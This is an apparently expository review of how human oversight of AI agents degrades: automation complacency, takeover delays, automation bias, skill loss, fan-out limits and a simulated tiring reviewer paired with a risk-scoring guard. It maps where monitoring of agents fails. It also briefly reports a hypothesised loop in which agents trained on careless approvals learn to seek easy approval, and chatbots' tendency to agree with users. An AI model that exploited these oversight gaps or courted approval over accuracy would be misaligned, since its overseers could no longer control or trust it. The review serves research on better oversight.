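Automating one task can also slow people down at another. In an experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots always did their own tracking and monitoring but got different amounts of help with targeting. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer found the target and fired by itself.

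Endsley later called the general pattern the automation conundrum. She writes in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on, and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. Laboratory experiments like hers can show the loss of awareness but are too short to show people losing a skill over years.

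### How long a takeover takes

Bainbridge argued that operators are slow to take over because the knowledge they need takes time to build up. Operators who are in control carry in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has not had this preparation and can act only on minimal information.

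Researchers have measured this most often in cars. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, heard or felt a warning, or faced a more urgent situation.

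Those figures cover the driver's first response, such as steering or braking, but regaining full control takes much longer. Schwarz, in a paper on automated vehicles, cites data suggesting that drivers need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to fully stabilize it. So a driver may have their hands on the wheel for more than ten seconds before they are really in control.

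The engineer can stop her agent and then think, while a driver has to keep steering. Bainbridge made the same distinction. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and saw the real difficulty in processes such as flight, which somebody has to keep stable. The seconds that matter so much in driving are therefore a poor guide to overseeing agents. But the engineer still has to do the slower work of understanding the situation again, which after a long session may mean reading back through hundreds of commands.

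### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the plane was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and in turbulence.

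The fault lasted less than a minute. The standard procedure was to hold a set pitch and thrust until the readings came back, but the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but did not work out the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

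The crash closely fits Bainbridge's argument. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, because the autopilot normally does the flying in cruise. They belonged to the second generation of operators she described, who never learned the manual skills. She also wrote that operators can sometimes "buy time" with well-rehearsed manual responses, but only if they practise often.

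The sudden handover was only part of the cause, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. The stall warning also misled this crew. At very low measured speeds, the aircraft's computers treated the readings as invalid and stopped the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems that "fail obviously", and this one did the opposite. A supporter of Hollnagel could also say that the crew had too little time and slipped into scrambled control during those four minutes, and the crash gives no way to tell which account is right.

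### Accepting the machine's answer

People can also make mistakes while the machine is still running, by accepting its suggestions, even wrong ones, instead of checking for themselves. This is called automation bias. It differs from the vigilance decrement because the person has a specific suggestion that she is expected to judge. Seeing the machine's answer before forming her own may make her more inclined to agree with it, an effect known as anchoring.

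*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* compared three aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory control task. People had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, but they showed automation bias with all three. Having the engineer approve each of the agent's actions may therefore keep her able to take over, but she may still follow the agent when it is wrong.

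The same researchers found that some people accepted wrong advice because they did not finish checking it. Others saw information that contradicted the aid and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. An engineer who opens the record counts before she approves a deletion has avoided only the first of these mistakes, so a log showing that she opened them does not prove that she checked properly. Developers who approve a dangerous command may be making any of the three.

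### Losing the skill itself

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

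The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5) is large in practice, because about a fifth of the patients with detectable adenomas may have gone undiagnosed.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more tired. Patients in the two periods may also have differed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the marker and searched less actively without it, a habit they could reverse quickly. The study did not follow them for long enough to show whether they had lost skill or only changed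 their habits.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues combine these strands into one claim about agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than its user can review, so the user falls back on quick, intuitive judgement, a habit that routine approvals also encourage. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge that a good review needs. As the agent improves, its user becomes less prepared for the rare case that matters. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as enforced breaks and regular work without AI.

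Their paper is an argument built on earlier research, with no new data. Much of that research did not involve agents.

| Claim | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence carried over |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills they stop using | Personal accounts | Medicine and older automation |
| People think less critically | Personal accounts | Writing essays with chatbots |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Interviews and personal accounts | Endsley's experiments and Bainbridge's argument |
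| People accept answers too easily | Interviews, personal accounts and reports of approval fatigue | Decision aids and chatbot answers |
| Careless approvals train agents to seek easy approval | None | Flattery by chatbots |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The researchers chose people who used agents heavily. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and passing tests as proof that its code was correct. Developers also described feeling distant from the code they had to review.

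The interviews are good evidence that experienced people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but weak evidence of decline, because they do not show how carefully the same people checked their work before they had agents. Relying on tests is also an old habit among programmers, and sometimes a sensible one. Samir Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the position paper, so the evidence about agents comes from a fairly small group of researchers.

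Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who write essays with a chatbot show reduced connectivity between brain regions. This does not establish a lasting loss of ability, because we would expect people to use their brains differently when a machine does part of the job. Writing an essay is also a different task from supervising a migration.

The paper's most worrying claim is also its most speculative. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. As support, they note that chatbots agree with users more often than other people do, and that users prefer chatbots that agree with them.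 They cite no case of an agent going through the whole loop.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned when to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The vigilance research gives some reason for hope. The Academies' chapter describes an experiment in which people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline. But such practice works for simple signals that always look the same, and an agent's mistakes seldom look alike.

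Bainbridge qualified this view by observing that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice controlling and thinking about their plant, and that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. A developer who corrects a coding agent several times a day gets similar practice. On this reasoning, supervision would decline most among people who use the most reliable agents, and on the tasks those agents rarely get wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that compares these users with others.

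## The view that one person's attention covers only so many agents

An engineer who plans ahead and has kept all her skills can still think hard about only one agent at a time. If a second agent needs a decision while she is checking the first, it has to wait or proceed without her. Hollnagel's time condition concerns a single action and its deadline, but researchers who work on robots and drones have studied the same shortage of time across several machines. They have tried to calculate fan-out, the number of machines that one person can keep working effectively.

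### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich begin with the decline in a robot's performance once its user stops attending to it. Neglect time is how long the robot keeps working acceptably after that point. To measure it, researchers choose a sign of current performance, such as how fast the robot is approaching its goal, and set a lowest acceptable value. Neglect time ends when performance drops below that value, and interaction time is how long the user then needs to bring it back above.

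Suppose each of the engineer's agents works well for 9 minutes on its own and then needs 1 minute of her time. A full cycle lasts 10 minutes, and each agent takes up one of them. While the first agent works alone she can attend to nine others in turn, and she gets back to the first just as it needs her. So she can keep ten agents going. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

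The added 1 is the agent she is attending to. By the same formula, if each check takes her 60 seconds, she can supervise three agents only if each can safely run for 2 minutes between checks.

Ten agents would take up all of her time, which nobody can sustain for long. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. She would reach 70% with seven agents.

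Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep moving at once, falls when the robots are faster. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people race simulated robots through mazes to find targets, with cash prizes for the winners. The simplest robots stopped at obstacles, others bounced off them, and the most advanced planned a way around them. With 18 robots available, people kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest kind moving, 2.94 of the bouncing kind and 5.11 of the planning kind. When Olsen and Wood then tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could no longer keep even one moving. The robots were as capable as before, but they reached the next obstacle sooner. A faster AI agent likewise reaches its next doubtful decision sooner.

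Interaction time is harder to determine. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: looking over all the robots to choose which needs help, recalling what the chosen robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving it the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows, so if the formula uses a fixed interaction time, it is likely to overestimate how many robots one person can handle when teams are large.

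Making machines more independent does not always raise fan-out either. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. If the instructions take long enough to write, the user gains nothing. An engineer faces a similar problem when she spends an hour writing a specification so that her agent can run unattended for two hours.

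### The time machines spend waiting

In the simple formula, a person turns to each machine the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that machines spend waiting, and distinguished three kinds of wait. A machine waits while the person works out what to do about it. It waits in a queue while she deals with another machine. It also waits when she has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs her. They count the first kind as part of interaction time and add the other two:

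fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the engineer's agents waits 2 minutes per interaction, fan-out falls from ten to four (9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1).

The formula arguably counts queueing time twice, because while one agent queues, the engineer is working on another, and that work already counts as interaction time. This does not apply to waiting caused by lost awareness, when she is doing nothing useful. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a forecast of how many machines someone will manage.

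They measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them in military service or officer training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the person changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while people worked on their problems, 35.0 seconds in queues, and 263.7 seconds because nobody had noticed that they needed attention. Typically, an operator forgot to tell a drone to fire and left it circling, or let it fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Slowness in noticing problems limited these operators more than slowness in solving them.

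When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits into the formula, the number of drones it predicted one person could handle fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the computer gave. The 36% fall came with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that needed their attention. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but a dashboard for agents could distract people in the same way.

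### How many machines people manage in practice

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people send teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for the judgement a real robot might need from its operator. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside.

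People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more after that. They also lost significantly more robots with teams of six or eight than with two or four, partly because they had sent too many into the maze near the end. The researchers put the best team size at four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. They also estimated that people became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew.

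Crandall and Cummings then tested whether the fan-out formulas could have predicted this result from measurements at a single team size, and none did so consistently. The simple formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger teams, because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had little to do, so they kept interfering with routes that looked odd, while people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Adding waiting times made the predictions steadier but too low. The formulas are better for showing which changes help than for deciding how many agents to give an engineer.

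People can also supervise poorly when they have too few machines to watch. In an experiment in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and decided when to call in a separate operator. They monitored best with five to seven cars. With as few as three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars did not need. They took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). The university's article reports that performance dropped considerably at nine cars, but the paper's abstract reports that people could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant drop.

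Earlier estimates for vehicles and robots range from two to 12 per person, largely because researchers asked people to do different things for each machine. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports work with expert drone operators, in which one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but manage the missions of no more than three. An engineer might likewise be able to see that 15 agents are still running while properly directing only a few. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote driving, mentions commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles.

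Grouping machines can let one person oversee more of them. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, people found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder, partly because the drones increasingly affected one another. The researchers let people direct teams of drones instead of single ones, and software handled much of the coordination. Engineers can do something similar by having one agent direct several others, although they then see even less of what each one does.

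### What carries over to AI agents

A robot stops when it hits an obstacle, and its user can see this. But an agent that has made a wrong assumption usually carries on, and its log may look much the same as before, so its user may not notice that its neglect time has ended.

Olsen and Goodrich noticed a milder version of this problem. A robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end, so it looks effective but gets no nearer to success. Their users could often see the dead end and turn the robot early. Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured in advance were too long, partly for this reason and partly because users didn't trust the robots and gave them shorter tasks. An engineer overseeing an agent seldom has a map that shows the dead end, so she may leave the agent alone for too long.

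Suppose her agents ask for help every 9 minutes, but one typically makes its first serious mistake after 2 minutes. Her fan-out is ten if she counts the time between requests, but only three if she counts the time before the mistake. She can't tell from the requests which figure is right, and if she relies on the fan-out of ten, each agent may build on its mistake for another 7 minutes.

An agent that does well on short tasks may still fail on longer ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes tests of nine language models on chains of tool calls. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, solved every task of two or four steps, 87% of those with eight steps and only 13% of those with 16. Tests of up to four steps would have given no reason to expect this drop. The models were old or small, and current agents often finish software work that would take a person a day, so 16 steps shouldn't be taken as today's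 limit.

How well a supervisor can estimate neglect time also depends on the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that software suits agents because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. Long-range planning may have no right answer to check against, and an early error compounds through every later step. Fan-out estimates from software therefore probably don't transfer to agents that plan a budget or draft a contract. Even within software, a test reveals only the mistakes someone thought to test for.

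Long runs create a different difficulty because they take longer to check. In measurements from *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), coding tasks often last more than ten minutes and research tasks can last several hours. If an agent can run for three hours and the engineer needs one minute to deal with it, the simple formula allows her 181 agents, but nobody can check three hours of work in a minute. If she needs half an hour, her fan-out is seven, and if she needs an hour and a half, it is three. As agents work alone for longer, their supervisors can oversee more of them only if checking time grows more slowly than running time.

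An engineer cannot read everything that even one coding agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce about 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads roughly 5. At those rates, a minute of one agent's output takes six to nine minutes to read. People who supervise several agents must therefore be reading only a small part of the output, and the number of agents they can supervise depends on how well they choose that part.

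Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most worked with two to four. One sent small, separate tasks to as many as 20 sessions in the cloud. These numbers are close to the results with robots, but that may be a coincidence, and they don't measure how many agents the developers supervised well. The developers reported not noticing when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, the kind of waiting that dominated the drone experiment.

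The researchers then built a tool that shows which tasks depend on one another, records each agent's work, and has a dashboard that marks the agents waiting for the user. In an experiment, 16 people did sets of six short coding tasks with the tool and with their usual setup. With the tool, they finished 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They also reported that keeping track took less effort.

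They did not, however, report a significant gain in control or in how well they could redirect the agents. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, but the result fits Olsen and Wood's four parts of interaction time. A dashboard shortens the search for the agent that needs help, and a good summary shortens the time spent recalling its task. Neither does much to shorten the time the engineer needs to work out whether deleting the customer table is safe. Someone using a tool like this can therefore end up supervising more agents without having more control over any of them.

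Queues matter less for agents than for drones, because an agent loses only time while it waits, as long as it stops when it should. But the formulas assume that machines work independently, and coding agents often don't. Two agents that edit the same file can each do acceptable work and still break the program together, so the engineer has to check the combined changes as well as each agent's work.

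A person's workload can also depend on the machines' pace instead of her own capacity. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that reassigns military tasks whenever a unit's status changes. Each officer has to monitor as many items as the system produces, and has the least time to intervene when operations are moving fastest. Nobody enforces a fan-out limit there anymore, so the agents keep producing decisions whether or not the officer can attend to them.

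### A simulated reviewer who tires

When work piles up, even an alert reviewer has a reason to check less carefully. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this mathematically with a team that handles tasks either by hand or by checking AI drafts. Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the tasks behind it, so careful checking causes more total delay as the queue grows. In this model, AI can end a team's overload only if it reduces the total human attention the work needs, including the time spent correcting bad drafts later.

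Tiredness would make matters worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who approves or refuses an agent's actions and becomes less reliable with each one. A program called a guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends ("escalates") the rest to the reviewer. Turan used 125 actions, many deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups count as dangerous.

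The reviewer's reliability follows this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until ℓ exceeds C. Each further review lowers r by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

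A dangerous action can get through if the guard scores it too low and lets it run, or if the tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions to escalate so that the least danger got through.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard escalates everything |
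|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The middle row shows how this happens. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer handles about the last 60 at the lowest reliability. If it escalates 80 of them (64%), the reviewer handles only about 15 at that level. Some of the 45 actions that run automatically are dangerous, but the reviewer would have missed many of those anyway, and the fresher reviewer catches more of the dangerous actions that are escalated.

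Turan assumed the curve that describes how the reviewer tires, and no human reviewer took part. If reliability stayed constant, sending the reviewer one more action could only add a chance of catching something, so escalating everything would always let the least danger through. The best share to escalate falls below 100% because the formula makes each review reduce the reliability of later ones. If reliability fell much more gently, escalating everything would probably be best, since this guard gives low scores to some dangerous actions. Turan acknowledges that the result depends on the assumed curve and presents it as a reason to run a study with people.

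The simulation also assumes that the reviewer never recovers, whereas the people who watched Mackworth's clock recovered completely after a half-hour break. It assumes that harmless requests tire the reviewer as much as dangerous ones, and that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Turan acknowledges that real people make mistakes even when fresh, so more dangerous requests would get through in practice. The labels are one person's judgement. Three language models acting as reviewers, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

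This table therefore doesn't justify setting an agent to ask about 64% of its actions. The guard was weak on these cases, and a better one could leave far fewer decisions to the reviewer. A measured fall in detection over a session would support Turan's argument only if it were steep enough that showing reviewers the requests they never saw would have done more harm than good.

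## Does a shortage of time by itself worsen control?

In the fan-out formulas, an engineer with too many agents runs out of time and leaves some of them waiting. Hollnagel thought that people who feel short of time also choose their actions differently, looking less far ahead and relying on habit or chance. If he was right, a faster agent makes its supervisor's decisions worse as well as later.

Researchers who have tested Hollnagel's model mostly agree that having less time pushes people towards the reactive modes, but they disagree about whether this shift worsens performance. On the simplest reading of the model, people with little time perform worse because they have stopped planning. On the other view, reacting quickly is often right when time is short, and performance falls when a person's mode does not suit the situation or their remaining mental resources.

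The two views differ over people who keep planning when they are short of time. These people should do better than people who react if control depends on planning, but worse if it depends on matching how they work to the time available. On the mismatch view, an engineer who interrupts the deletion before she understands it is reacting well. Hollnagel could reply that she has little control over the migration, even if she saves the table.

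Hollnagel's writings support both views. In 1993 he expected strategic control to make performance more efficient and robust. But Lindbom and colleagues point out that in 2005 he and Woods preferred no single mode and treated the level of control as specific to the context. The answer affects the design of tools for supervisors. If lost planning does the harm, a tool should above all protect the time to plan. If the harm comes from a mismatch between the level of control and the context, the tool should also help a hurried person react well, for instance with a key that pauses every agent at once.

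### Teams that had the same amount of time

In 2001, Stanton and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of the model. Each of their 24 teams of four spent about an hour balancing a simulated gas network. Demand could change at any moment, and members noticed each change only afterwards. Each person ran one of four areas, and changing the overall flow incurred heavy penalties, so teams did best when their members coordinated. In half the teams, members worked together in one room, and in the other half they worked in separate locations, linked by video and telephone. Within each half, some teams saw a three-dimensional picture of the network and others saw a hexagon whose shape showed the forecast for the end of the day.

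The researchers recorded 280 changes of mode, 275 of them to a neighbouring mode, and took this as support for Hollnagel's idea that people move through the modes in order. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an observer who labels successive minutes on a four-step scale will mostly record single steps, whatever causes them. The teams' movement in both directions is more informative. They entered scrambled control 47 times and left it 45 times, so they did not steadily deteriorate.

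Teams in one room spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the hexagon, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the picture. The hexagon gave people less to look at and search for, which should have freed time for planning. The separated teams made little use of that time to plan. They tended to work independently, and if the hexagon went badly out of shape after the first few steps, they were forced to act. The researchers never varied the time available, so they could not test the effect of a shortage.

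The Lund University pilot that Lindbom and colleagues describe also compared groups with the same amount of time. In 2010, 22 experienced Swedish fire officers formed two groups of 11, each acting as the headquarters staff supporting a commander at an accident. They first handled a plane crash with 85 passengers for about an hour, then a crash involving a truck of hazardous goods for about two hours. The researchers assigned a mode to each five-minute interval, using recordings and a questionnaire that each group filled in together.

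During the plane crash, one group stayed in tactical control for the whole hour. The other hovered around opportunistic control and dropped into scrambled control three times, for five minutes each time. Both groups worked mostly tactically on the truck accident, perhaps because they had practised and had heard another lecture in between.

The group that struggled with the plane crash reported that it had not had enough time and could not attend to all the information. This fits Hollnagel's emphasis on perceived time, since both groups had the same amount of time. But two of the nine questionnaire items used to score control asked whether the group had enough time, and a "no" counted towards opportunistic or scrambled control, so part of the link between time and control mode was built into the measure. The study also did not measure how well either group handled the accidents, which the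 researchers left as a question for later work.

### Experiments that changed the time limit

Feigh and colleagues did vary the time. They had 16 students each manage a small airline with four aircraft after bad weather or a maintenance problem had disrupted its schedule. The students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to find a solution that stranded as few passengers as possible. Some useful information was not on the computer, and getting it took time. After each task the students rated their control from 1 (scrambled) to 10 (strategic), and the researchers ranked their solutions.

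The students reported more planning with 13 or 18 minutes than with 3. The more time they had, the more of the costly extra information they sought (correlation 0.65). This is useful evidence for Hollnagel because it is based on what the students did rather than how they described themselves. They felt significantly more time pressure with 3 minutes than with any longer limit, but felt pressure did not differ significantly among the longer limits. This suggests that time matters most when there is very little of it.

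The results for the quality of their solutions were less clear. The time limit had only a marginal overall effect on quality (p = 0.096, so differences this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten). Quality also did not differ significantly across the four control modes overall. The only significant difference between modes was between opportunistic and scrambled control, and many of the poor solutions occurred under scrambled control.

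Other poor solutions came from students who worked opportunistically with 8 minutes and from students who worked tactically with 3. Feigh and colleagues attribute these to a mismatch between planning and available time. Some students planned less than they had time for, while others attempted a plan they had no time to carry out. But neither view easily explains why some poor solutions came from students who worked tactically with 13 minutes, which should have been enough for a plan. The researchers also proposed the mismatch explanation after seeing the results of a small experiment, so it needed a separate test.

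The students' answers to the Task Load Index, NASA's standard workload questionnaire, suggest that time pressure does not simply overload people and that the control modes are not just levels of workload. The students' ratings of their frustration, time pressure and performance predicted which mode they reported, but their ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort did not. However, the students rated their control after finishing, so those who were frustrated by a bad result may have called their control scrambled for that reason.

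The last task tested a sudden change. Two minutes into an 8-minute task, the students learned that an aircraft had to divert because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 reported switching modes at some point in the task. They rated the task as more demanding, more hurried and more frustrating, but their solutions were not significantly worse. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate effect. This task always came last, so practice may have made up for some of the disruption.

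Karen Feigh tested a prototype display for airline operations with experts and reported the results in *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems* (2011). Designs made for one control mode helped people working in that mode and disrupted those working in others. A detailed view of an agent's plan could therefore help an engineer who has ten minutes but get in her way when she has ten seconds.

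Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Selection in Teams*, varied the time demands on pairs of people who searched for and retrieved objects in a simulation. Individuals and pairs kept up their performance by changing their control modes as the demands changed. This suggests that changing modes can be a way of coping, and that a cruder mode does not always produce worse results. An observer therefore cannot conclude that a supervisor is doing badly just because she has stopped planning.

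### Planning with too few resources

*Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich, *Human Factors*, 2026) tested the mismatch view more directly. In three sessions, 37 people played an air traffic control game at four levels of difficulty. The players answered questions about how they had been working and what mental resources they felt they had, and the researchers measured performance from the game's logs.

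As the task became harder, players felt they had fewer resources and moved towards the reactive modes. As they gained experience, they felt they had more resources and planned more. Perceived resources statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of difficulty on which mode players used. This supports Hollnagel's view that people respond to their own sense of the situation, and extends his idea from time to resources in general.

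Planning was associated with better performance when players felt they had plenty of resources and the task was complex. When they chose to plan despite feeling short of resources, performance declined. The mismatch view predicts this result, and the simple reading of Hollnagel cannot explain it.

The experiment does not show whether a shortage of time by itself worsens control, because the researchers changed the difficulty of the task and the players' experience, not the time alone. The players also chose their own modes, so someone who goes on planning as the traffic gets out of hand may be doing badly for other reasons, such as not having noticed the problem. Assigning the modes would separate these possibilities, although people probably can't be instructed to work at random.

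The effect of experience also connects this explanation with Bainbridge's. An engineer who loses skill by watching agents work may feel short of resources at a speed that would once have left her time to plan. It would then look as though the agent's speed alone had overwhelmed her, when her loss of practice was part of the cause.

### Taking AI advice against the clock

In the experiments described so far, nobody had to judge a proposal from an AI system, as someone approving an agent's action does. Evidence is mixed on whether people in a hurry check less and accept more wrong advice, as one would expect them to.

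Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested when people should see AI advice, with and without time pressure. Some saw it before making their own decision, some saw it afterwards, and others got a mixture of conditions, including no advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine staff, summarizes the result: under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster and about as accurately as the others. People who approve an agent's actions also see the proposal first. The result is encouraging about speed, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how people handle rare bad advice, because a person who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right will still score well.

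*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also describes earlier work in which people who had more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. This is the opposite of the usual expectation, but it isn't necessarily bad, because people who reconsider and find that the AI is right should change their minds.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates to help them. In each session, they had limited time for half the images.

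Researchers often measure how far advice moves a person with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5 because she moved half of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. People generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, a weight of 0.3, but general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk had an average weight of about 0.54. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it can fall outside the 0 to 1 range. To study anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's own estimate and the AI's.

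The experts' first estimates and the AI's had nearly equal influence. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, although the experts' first estimates still counted for slightly more. In about 7% of cases, experts gave up a correct judgement because the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Overall, the AI's advice made the experts more accurate. Time pressure made them less accurate when they worked alone, and the advice reduced that loss. Time pressure can therefore worsen people's own judgement and increase their reliance on an AI, while people with the AI still do better than people alone. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the experts always worked with the AI in the second session.

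It is not obvious how this applies to approving an agent's actions. An estimate can be slightly or very wrong, but the engineer can only allow the deletion or refuse it. For a yes-or-no approval, the finding that mistakes became no more frequent is therefore more relevant than the finding that they became larger. It is also less certain, because these mistakes were rare and a modest increase could easily have gone undetected among 28 experts. Reviewing a plan is more like estimating, because a hurried reviewer can correct too little of it.

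Experts who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided judgement, relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A supervisor's confidence is therefore ambiguous, since it may come from her own knowledge or from having the AI's answer in front of her.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on time pressure. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people depended more on automation when they were short of time, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on it less when time was critical. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task. One possible reason is that people in a hurry may ignore an aid if reading it takes longer than making the decision.

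More time does not guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made decisions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong, and some faced higher stakes than others. Those with more at stake took longer to decide, but they also tended to abandon correct first answers more often when the AI disagreed. The researchers describe this medium-sized difference as a trend. They varied the stakes and not the time, so the longer deliberation may only have been a sign of worry. Still, an engineer who hesitates for a minute before approving a deletion may not have spent that minute checking for a backup.

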